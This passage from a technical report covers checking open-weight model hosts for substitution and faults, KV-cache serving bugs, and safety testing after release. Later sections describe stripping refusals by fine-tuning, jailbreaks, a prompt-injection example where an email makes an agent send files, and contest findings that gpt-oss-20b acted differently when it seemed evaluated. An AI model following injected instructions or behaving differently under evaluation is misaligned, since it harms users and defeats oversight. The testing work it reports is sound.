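| CoreWeave, Parasail, SambaNova | 98% |
| Nebius, Scaleway | 97% |
| DeepInfra, two endpoints | 97% and 84% |
| Azure | 93% |
| Novita | 91% |
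| Cerebras | 87% |
| Groq | 86% |
| Together.ai | 77% |
| Google | 72% |

Amazon had the lowest score on the mathematics contest on August 20, 2025, and now has the highest index. Together.ai was level with the leaders then and is now second from last. The hosts may have changed their systems since then, or the contest may have missed weaknesses in tool calls and long documents. The two DeepInfra endpoints are 13 points apart, so a customer can't predict performance just from knowing the host.

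Small gaps in this table may be noise, and Amazon's 101% doesn't mean Amazon improved the model. The long-document part is the least reliable, with only 25 questions. In November, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with narrower margins of error for that part.

**Moonshot's verifiers.** Moonshot AI's first verifier for hosts focused on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's API does, and whether the calls fit the tool's schema.

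A simple count of tool calls would miss many disagreements. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's standard endpoint called a tool on 1,286 of 4,000 prompts. Suppose a host does so on 1,300, but only 1,100 of these are the same prompts. The totals look almost identical, yet the F1 score, which measures the overlap, is

F1 = 2 × 1,100 / (1,286 + 1,300) = 85%

Even a perfect copy wouldn't score 100%, because with random sampling the model calls a tool on a borderline prompt in some runs and not in others. A host's F1 score is therefore only meaningful relative to the score that Moonshot's API gets when compared with itself.

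None of the 1,286 calls broke the schema, so by the rule of three, Moonshot's true error rate is below about 0.23%. An engineer who tried to reproduce the result with vLLM called the first attempt "broken", although the weights came directly from Moonshot's repository.

Moonshot AI extended the tool to its reasoning model in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, and its *K2 Vendor Verifier* page has results by host from November 15, 2025. Moonshot released a larger set of six checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, and a host has to pass it before moving on to the others. Two checks test image input and one tests tool calls. Another uses AIME 2025, because long answers expose quantization damage and cache errors that don't show up in short ones. The last is a coding test that Moonshot keeps private because it depends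 on the company's own test environment.

A full run took about 15 hours on 16 graphics processors. A large host can do that for every major update, but few customers can. For 2026, Moonshot AI has given reference scores for its own API, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, and promised a public leaderboard of hosts. Its announcement includes no results for other hosts. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find errors before customers do. This early access may well help more than a leaderboard.

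MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar verifier for its own models. OpenRouter instead measures each host's tool-call errors in the live requests it forwards. Real traffic includes the long, messy sessions that fixed prompts leave out, and a host can't prepare for it. But a fair comparison would need similar requests on each host, and hosts have different customers. If one host serves mostly long agent sessions and another mostly single questions, the first will probably have more errors even if both run identical software.

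### Comparing samples from a host and a reference

Benchmarks measure whether answers are right. A customer may also want to know whether a host is running the advertised model at all, and for that it's enough to test whether the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as the reference's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem. They collect several answers to each prompt from both sides and count how many positions in a pair of answers match. If k(x, y) is that count, x and x′ are answers from the reference, and y and y′ are answers from the host, the distance between the two is

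D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over pairs. This is a form of maximum mean discrepancy. If both sides run the same model, answers match equally well within and between the groups, and D is zero.

Suppose the reference answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 80% of the time, while the host does so 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two host answers with probability 0.52, and one answer from each with probability 0.56. So D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. To test whether chance could explain a value this large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time.

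With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences included 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and hidden watermarks. The test was much less likely to detect a host using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, though few customers would mind that change.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 failed. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. In one example, the prompt was a passage about a book on horror films, and Perplexity's model named the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference samples varied. Sampling at a temperature below the requested 1.0 could cause this repetition, so the weights may have been correct. Together.ai passed every test. The paper discloses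 that Liang, a coauthor, is one of the company's founders, and says that nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

A failed test shows that the outputs differ, and different outputs aren't necessarily worse. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found two further weaknesses. The distance between two copies of the same model could be quite large, even from a reputable host, because their engines differed. A host can also hide a cheaper model by using it for only some requests. If the host replaces a share ρ of its answers, the difference between the distributions is multiplied by ρ, and D, a squared distance, is multiplied by ρ². At 10%, the 0.08 in the example becomes 0.0008.

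Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues proposed a rank-based test in 2025. The tester gets one answer to each prompt from the host and generates 100 on a local copy of the model, then ranks all of them by their probability under the local model. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, too many host answers near one end of the ranking suggest a different model. The host sees each prompt only once, but the tester must generate 100 answers for every one received.

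### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests start from a single reference, but honest hosts use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these differences from the use of another model. They reasoned that a changed setting makes all of a host's answers slightly more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces a few very surprising answers.

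They run each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and calculate

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, −ln of its probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise that the model itself would produce at that point. They choose the temperature that makes the z scores of all the answers sum as close to zero as possible, which cancels most of the effect of the host's settings. Then they count the answers that still have a z above 3. The host fails if the count exceeds the most that honest settings normally produce, which was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

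To measure power, they replaced 10% of the answers with answers from another model. With 200 answers, the test caught the substitution this often:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
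| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 100% |

The second and third rows use the same substitute model, but the result for ordinary answers falls from 69% to zero when the developer hosts it. The test may therefore have detected the other host's settings as much as the older model.

False alarms were rare. Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints that they assumed were honest, and none failed more than 6.9% of the time. But an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with ordinary ones. The test isn't meant to catch quantization, because the researchers count some 4-bit versions among the honest settings. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights almost always passed with short answers.

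One test costs at most 16 cents in API charges and takes at most eight minutes on a graphics processor. The tester also needs hardware that can run the advertised model, which is easy enough to get for a model with 27 billion parameters but not for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion.

In the same experiments, the older test by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test never caught the 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which lowers their power. The three tests may rank differently when someone without a method of their own compares them.

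A test with a low false-alarm rate can still flag honest hosts if it runs often enough. OpenRouter listed 49 endpoints for GLM-5.3. If all of them were honest, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail two or three, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test with new prompts before complaining.

### Watching for changes

Checking whether a host has changed anything since last week takes far fewer tokens. Some hosts return the log-probability of each token, which carries far more information than the token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that uses these values and needs 28 tokens of input and 20 of output, compared with about 29,000 and 20,000 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers queried endpoints every hour and compared each day's values with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven hosts, 34 of them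 in open-weight models. They asked two of the hosts about these findings, and neither would give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

This method can't tell a new fault from a repair. It would have flagged Azure's correction in August 2025 but would never flag a host that had been wrong from the first day. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also aim to make monitoring cheap, and they count a new system prompt as a change, just like new weights.

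*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models from single-token answers. When asked for a random number, language models pick some numbers too often, and those numbers differ from model to model. Collecting a few hundred such answers costs very little and doesn't require log-probabilities.

### Could a host cheat on the test?

A dishonest host could send anything that looks like a test to the full model and everything else to a cheaper one. Many tests would be easy to spot. The AIME problems and OpenAI's script are public, Gao and colleagues send each prompt about ten times, and few ordinary customers ask for a random number repeatedly. Mei and colleagues cite work showing that hosts can also fake the fingerprints that some tests rely on.

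Customers can make tests harder for a host to recognize by making them look like ordinary use. The rank-based test and API-TAIL need only one answer to each prompt, and the prompts can come from real conversations. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the rank-based test as robust to hosts that try to evade detection. A customer can also use prompts from their own work and spread them over several days. The host would then have to guess which requests are tests, and every wrong guess would cost it money or risk exposure.

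It also helps that most of the faults hosts have admitted were mistakes. Azure's old engine ignored the reasoning setting for everyone, including Artificial Analysis, so a public benchmark was enough to expose it. Scores as low as 72% suggest that at least some hosts don't give well-known tests special treatment, but a host that did so successfully would be among those with good scores.

Cai and colleagues consider output tests unreliable when a host is determined to cheat and the substitution is subtle, and they find hardware attestation more promising. The chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature. A cryptographic proof of each answer would be stronger still, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one output of a network with 68 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of GLM-5.3. Both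 methods need the host's cooperation. Attestation would also have done little for Azure's customers in August 2025, because Azure was running the right weights on an old version of vLLM and could truthfully have attested to that.

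## Failures that appear only under heavy load

A host can run the right weights on a current engine and still return garbled text when it is busy. In the spring of 2026, people using Z.ai's GLM-5 in coding agents complained of garbled output, repetition and rare characters, but Z.ai's engineers couldn't reproduce these problems in their ordinary tests. They eventually found two timing errors in the serving system, the machines and programs that run a model for many users at once. Both errors damaged the KV cache, which stores the engine's results for earlier tokens.

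### What the KV cache contains

For each token in the text, every layer of the network computes a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. To process the newest token, the layer also computes a query q and compares it with the keys k₁, …, kₙ of all tokens so far. It then mixes their values:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of a key. The tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence on what comes next.

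The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the engine stores them. In the Copilot data, the median prompt is 68,000 tokens and the median output is 247. For a call of that size, an engine that reprocessed all the text at each step would process about 17 million tokens instead of 68,000.

The cache for one GLM-5 conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 6.25 GiB of memory, according to Umans AI's *GLM-5 vs Kimi-K2.5*. All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so 100 conversations of that length take up about 625 GiB. A busy engine therefore reuses memory almost as soon as a conversation frees it.

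A damaged key-value cache can change a model's output without causing a crash. If some of the cached keys and values come from another conversation, the attention computation still runs, and the model continues from a mix of the two conversations.

### Reading and writing on different machines

An engine can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which is called prefill. It then writes the answer in many small steps, which is called decode. If one machine does both, a very long prompt can delay other users' answers, so large hosts often use separate machines for the two stages. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), a DaoCloud team describes serving GLM-5.2 on 24 graphics processors, with four groups for prefill and one for decode. This uneven split suits coding agents because, as llm-d puts it, an agent's turn is mostly reading.

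The cache then has to travel from one machine to the other. NVIDIA describes the steps for the engine SGLang:

1. The request reaches a decode machine, which contacts a prefill machine.
2. The decode machine reserves memory for the cache.
3. The prefill machine processes the prompt and produces the cache.
4. The prefill machine writes the cache directly into the reserved memory, while the decode machine keeps checking whether the transfer has finished.

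The fourth step uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the other's processor. This is fast, but it means no program on the receiving side inspects the data as it arrives. According to llm-d, SGLang sends every request along this path, including short ones for which the transfer takes more time than it saves.

### Reproducing the failures

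Z.ai described its investigation in a post called "Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving", published around April 30, according to Hacker News listings. The rates and thresholds here come from a news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, which uses Z.ai's other name. These figures have not been checked against Z.ai's post, and two of them look doubtful.

Z.ai was handling hundreds of millions of calls from coding agents every day. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the failures locally, so they concluded that the weights were probably not the main cause. When they simulated the production system, varied the ratio of prefill to decode machines and increased the load, failures appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The search took weeks.

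Z.ai also linked the garbled output to "heavy workloads" in an email to developers, quoted on the news-tracking page *GLM-5*. A digest of a Chinese article about the post, *GLM-5*, gives the same two causes as the news summary. Both accounts come from Z.ai, so they confirm what the company wrote but not that its diagnosis was right.

Even with a working simulation, testing a repair takes many requests. If 4 in 10,000 requests failed before the repair, the rule of three requires about 7,500 requests under load without a failure to show any improvement.

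### A late write into reused memory

The first error occurred when a request ended early, for example because a user cancelled it or it took too long:

1. A decode machine reserves memory for request A, and a prefill machine starts to send A's cache.
2. Request A ends, and the decode machine frees the memory.
3. The decode machine gives the same memory to request B, whose cache arrives there.
4. The last part of A's cache, still on its way, arrives and overwrites part of B's.
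5. The model continues B's conversation from a mixture of the two.

Person B did nothing unusual, and rerunning B's prompt would almost certainly work. Someone who runs GLM-5 at home on one machine wouldn't encounter this fault, because that setup doesn't send a cache over the network.

Load matters because it shortens the time before the engine reuses freed memory. Suppose an engine has 1,000 free blocks, fills 10 a second and always takes the block that has been free longest. A freed block then waits 100 seconds before reuse, and a write that arrives 0.2 seconds late does no harm. If only five blocks are free and the engine fills 100 a second, the wait is 0.05 seconds, so the same late write goes into a block that now holds another user's conversation. A lightly loaded test machine could process millions of requests without reusing blocks that quickly.

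To fix this, Z.ai made the decode machine wait for the prefill machine's confirmation before reusing the memory. When a request ends early, the decode machine notifies the prefill machine, which confirms that reuse is safe only if no write has started or every write has finished. This keeps memory occupied a little longer, and the system needs a rule for when the confirmation never arrives.

SGLang's documentation describes two related precautions. A prefill machine can't start writing until the decode machine has supplied the destination, and it clears its own records of the transfer before reporting success.

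*AgentX industry impact · Inference engine*, by SemiAnalysis, describes a similar fault in software for AMD chips. The software used a ring buffer, a block of memory that a program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. When the program reused a slot that another part of it still needed, it produced wrong output rather than slowing down. SemiAnalysis notes that a test with one prompt of 8,000 tokens doesn't reveal the fault, because the buffer never fills up.

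### A read before the data had arrived

If a user pauses, the engine may move the conversation's cache from the graphics processor to the computer's larger main memory, and copy it back when the user returns. SGLang's system for this is called HiCache. To save time, an engine can copy the cache one layer at a time while it computes. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* reports that this overlap can reduce the delay from reading the cache almost to zero.

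Overlapping copying with computation is safe only if each layer's data arrives before the computation needs it. If a layer takes 0.8 milliseconds to copy and 1 millisecond to compute, copying stays ahead. But if other transfers slow copying to 1.6 milliseconds a layer, the computation reaches the second layer before its data has arrived. In Z.ai's system, nothing made the computation wait, so it could read memory that still contained old or incomplete data.

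GLM-5's attention may have made this worse. A small component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens and chooses which ones the layer attends to. The indexer has its own cache, and if that cache isn't ready, the indexer can choose the wrong tokens. The layer then ignores relevant parts of the conversation, even if the main cache is correct.

A graphics processor runs operations in queues called streams. Operations within a stream run in order, but different streams run independently. Z.ai copied the cache in one stream and computed in another. It fixed the failure by adding a synchronization point before the indexer, where the computing stream waits until the copying stream has loaded the indexer's cache.

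Putting both jobs in the same stream would also prevent the error, but they could no longer overlap. For GLM-5.3, vLLM accepts this loss of overlap when copying in the other direction, from the graphics processor to main memory. It waits until the model has finished a pass, then copies the relevant layers together in the model's own stream (vLLM, *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1*, 2026).

Z.ai also tried to ease the bottleneck in the prefill machines that both errors had revealed. With its LayerSplit scheme, each processor stores the caches for only some layers and receives the others it needs from other processors just before using them. With GLM-5.1, this raised throughput by 10% to 132% for requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, when the engine could reuse 90% of the cached data. LayerSplit makes overload less likely, but it adds another transfer that runs during computation and must be synchronized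 correctly.

### Rates that don't fit together

According to the news summary, the first repair reduced the failure rate from over 0.001%, or about one failure in 100,000 requests, to below 0.0003%. The simulation had produced failures at 30 to 50 times the pre-repair rate.

Both could be true, because Z.ai's engineers had set up the simulation to provoke failures, while a production average includes quiet hours. Someone may also have added percent signs to plain fractions. As fractions, 0.001 and 0.0003 are 10 and 3 failures per 10,000 requests, which is much closer to the simulation's rate.

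On either reading, the repair removed at least about 70% of the failures. The number that remained is far less certain, and at 200 million requests a day it could be up to 600 or up to 60,000. Some of them may have come from the second error, and some repetition may have come from the weights.

### Drafts as an alarm

Z.ai also used speculative decoding to spot damaged answers as they happened. In this technique, a small component drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. Hosts use it because it saves computing time. In llm-d's tests of GLM-5.2, the same 32 processors could serve at least eight times as many simultaneous requests with it, at 30 tokens per second each.

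Suppose the draft gives a token x the probability q(x), and the full model gives it p(x). In the standard method, the engine accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

In speculative decoding, if the main model rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give a token. Each token x then appears with total probability min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x), so drafting makes the model faster without changing how likely each answer is.

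The chance that the engine accepts a drafted token is Σ min(p(x), q(x)), summed over the vocabulary, where p and q are the probabilities that the full model and the draft assign to token x. It measures how well the draft agrees with the full model, and the engine gets this information without extra computation. Z.ai noticed that when the output was garbled or contained rare characters, the engine accepted very few drafted tokens, which suggested a damaged cache. When the output was repetitive, the engine accepted nearly all of them, because a loop is easy to predict.

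The company set the engine to stop an answer if the average accepted length falls below 1.4 after the first 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96. A retry should usually help if the cache caused the problem, since the same error is unlikely to happen twice. However, a user watching the answer appear may already have seen more than 100 bad tokens.

For comparison, NVIDIA measured an average accepted length of 2.69 for GLM-5.2 with three drafted tokens. Engines usually count the token that the full model adds itself, so the length can range from 1 to 4 here. A length of 2.69 then corresponds to an acceptance rate of (2.69 − 1)/3, or 56%, and 1.4 corresponds to 13%.

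With the limit at 1.4, a typical answer would practically never trigger the alarm by chance, even at Z.ai's volume. At an average of 2.69 tokens per pass, the engine needs about 48 passes to write 128 tokens. If the model accepts each drafted token independently, the standard error of the average over 48 passes is about 0.18, which puts 1.4 about seven standard errors below normal.

EAGLE3 is a separately trained draft model. In Hugging Face's *EAGLE3 acceptance rate varies significantly across prompt distributions*, a user of GLM-5.1 found that the acceptance rate for its drafts depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Someone replied that the cause was a mismatch between the draft model's training data and real traffic, and reported longer accepted drafts after further training on Chinese business data. The acceptance rate for GLM-5's built-in drafting layer may vary less, but unusual languages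 or subjects probably affect it too.

If a healthy model averaged 1.6 instead of 2.69 on some kind of prompt, the same calculation suggests that about 2% of its answers would fall below 1.4 at the 128-token mark. If such prompts made up 1% of traffic, they would cause two false alarms per 10,000 requests, nearly as many as the real failures in Z.ai's simulation. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, there would be 20 false alarms for every real failure. Most of the false alarms would affect people with unusual requests, whose retries would also be more likely to fail the check.

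The upper limit on the acceptance rate can also stop a correct answer. An agent that copies a long file with one changed line produces very predictable text. If the engine drafts three tokens at a time and accepts each with probability 0.99, the acceptance rate is about 98%, which is high enough to trigger the limit. In the news summary, the 128-token minimum applies only to the lower limit, but the upper limit needs a minimum too. Otherwise, a few lucky drafts at the start could end a good answer.

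Other hosts can't simply copy Z.ai's numbers. For GLM-5.2, LMSYS (2026) reported accepted lengths that often reached five or more, which is impossible with three drafted tokens. If the engine drafts five, an accepted length of five is an acceptance rate of 80%. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* also warns against comparing figures from different engines, because they can implement acceptance differently. Each host has to measure normal values on its own traffic, and again whenever it changes the draft model.

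The alarm misses some failures. The median model call in the Copilot data produced 247 tokens, which suggests that many calls end before the 128-token mark. Mild damage to the cache might also leave the text fluent but wrong, for example if the model stops following one instruction. In that case, the draft and the full model could agree as often as usual.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's closed Claude models saw some of the same symptoms for other reasons. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

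| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers with Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault in token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | September 4 and 12 |

Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused the problems. The first bug sent short requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens, and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 misrouted more requests, raising the share to 16% in the worst hour on August 31.

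About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect this many people because agents make so many calls. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual requests weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

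The second fault resembled GLM-5's garbled text. A speed optimization sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault began with a rounding problem. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Suppose one step takes the highest probability as 0.4012, while another rounds it to 0.4004. A rule that keeps only tokens at or above 0.4012 would then discard the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed this token being dropped at a temperature of zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.

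In August 2025, its engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. This exposed a second problem. The software used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly, and for certain batch sizes the search returned completely wrong results. A batch is the group of requests an engine processes together, and its size usually depends on how many requests are waiting. So this fault could have varied with traffic even though nobody had lowered quality on purpose. The postmortem doesn't give failure rates by batch size or time of day, which would show whether it did.

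The fault's behavior also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. It also switched to an exact search after finding that this no longer slowed the system down much.

Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change a score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still identifying affected models on September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault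 began.

### Checking a system while it is busy

Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Engineers can check for a load-dependent fault by sending the same prompts at busy and quiet times and comparing the token probabilities. Small differences are normal, because computers round after each addition and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. Engineers have to learn how large these differences usually are before they can recognise a damaged cache.

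Finding faults this rare takes many test prompts, but checking the cache directly could avoid the need for them. The prefill machine could calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data in a block, and send it with the cache. If the decode machine calculates a different number, the block has changed. With a 32-bit checksum, random damage would go unnoticed only about once in four billion cases. The check could run on every request and catch damage even when the answer is short or the text looks normal.

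However, the check can miss damage that happens after it runs. In Z.ai's first error, B's cache could arrive intact and pass the check, and A's late write could then damage it. To catch this, the engine would have to repeat the check while it writes the answer, which takes time. Z.ai's rule that memory stays reserved until all writes have finished prevents the damage, provided every program in the system follows it.

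## Safety failures found after release

Many users who got garbled text from GLM-5 complained because they wanted it to stop. Someone who gets a working plan for a cyberattack may be happy with it and won't report it, and if the model runs on their own computer, nobody else can see the answer. For failures like this, the share that users report (r in the formula for expected reports, N × p × r) is almost zero.

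People who want a harmful answer also keep trying until they get one. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, and a host closes an account after 20 refusals. A customer has about a 0.2% chance of success before losing the account. Someone who runs the same weights at home can make 30,000 attempts, which gives a 95% chance of success. They can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing.

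Other safety failures harm the users themselves. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may send the attacker the user's files. The user would want this fixed but may never notice it, because the agent's reply can look normal.

The developer of a closed model can look for both kinds of failure. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported accounts that misused its models, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can detect and respond to misuse this way only on its own endpoint.

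### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not add safeguards to the models or revoke access after release. It therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous an adversary could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which the researchers call malicious fine-tuning. They acted as an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch.

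They first trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. The biology results varied with the kind of knowledge tested:

| Biology test | Human scores | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two |
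| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on professional-level hacking exercises. No model that OpenAI tested could complete any of five simulated network attacks, even with hints.

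OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

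Because the model's refusals were so easy to remove, the case for release depended on what the model could not do. But filtering the training data didn't seem to limit its abilities much. The model was trained on about half as much biology-related data as OpenAI's o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR's own table lists eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how OpenAI drew its conclusion from them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to a confidential draft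 but said its conclusions hadn't changed.

The threat model also left out some actors. METR gives the example of a biology company that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. The conclusion may become outdated, because the weights will still be available when people have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI relied on the same tests when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content. It decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

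### The contest on gpt-oss-20b

On August 5, 2025, the day it released the gpt-oss models, OpenAI opened a public contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to find harmful behaviour in gpt-oss-20b that nobody had reported. According to a copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with evidence that others could reproduce. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each.

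Contestants could inspect the weights but not change them, so the contest could not test retrained copies, which are the most obvious danger with an open-weight model.

More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Durner, a contestant, reported more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The copy of the rules lists only 207 submissions, so it probably dates from before the deadline.

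*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b behaved in risky ways about 70% of the time when a harmless request included a numerical target. The model also got stuck in reasoning loops, but it resisted standard harmful prompts well when they were in the proper chat format.

Other contestants found weaknesses in how the model prioritizes instructions. Charles Ye and Jasmine C. showed that it could treat text from a user as its own reasoning about policy. They checked this by examining the model's internal activations, and their finding also held for the closed model o4-mini. Durner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, reported that the model did not reliably rank instructions by their source and behaved inconsistently when it seemed to be under evaluation. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its model card, where it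 wrote that both gpt-oss models were generally worse than o4-mini at following system instructions over conflicting ones from users.

A top-20 team that included Shuo Chen studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. According to MCML, the work points towards safeguards that don't depend on the chat template. If a model's refusals depend on the right format, a host with a faulty template may be serving a model that is less safe as well as less capable.

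The model also had fundamentally different weaknesses when it ran as an agent, so testing the model alone can miss some of them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares attacks on the two setups, using 38 harmful goals that the model refused when asked directly. The tests used low reasoning effort, and the results might differ at higher settings.

None of these findings measures how often ordinary users encounter safety failures. The judges rewarded novel and severe failures, so contestants had an incentive to look for unusual cases. The 70% figure applies only to the requests in that experiment.

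OpenAI responded publicly mainly by judging the entries and holding a workshop in October, where fifteen teams presented their work. It doesn't seem to have released a corrected gpt-oss-20b or said which findings it used in training later models. OpenAI may have used the findings privately, but nothing suggests that a copy downloaded in August 2025 is any safer than before the contest.

### Evaluations by government institutes

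The US centre CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models after release. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's were behind in performance, cost and security. Its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking was mainly about capabilities. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

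CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 22 days after that model's release, covers safeguards in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the 8-bit version on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores, which makes a hosting fault unlikely. It then tested four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) | Refused most of them |
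| Developing software exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
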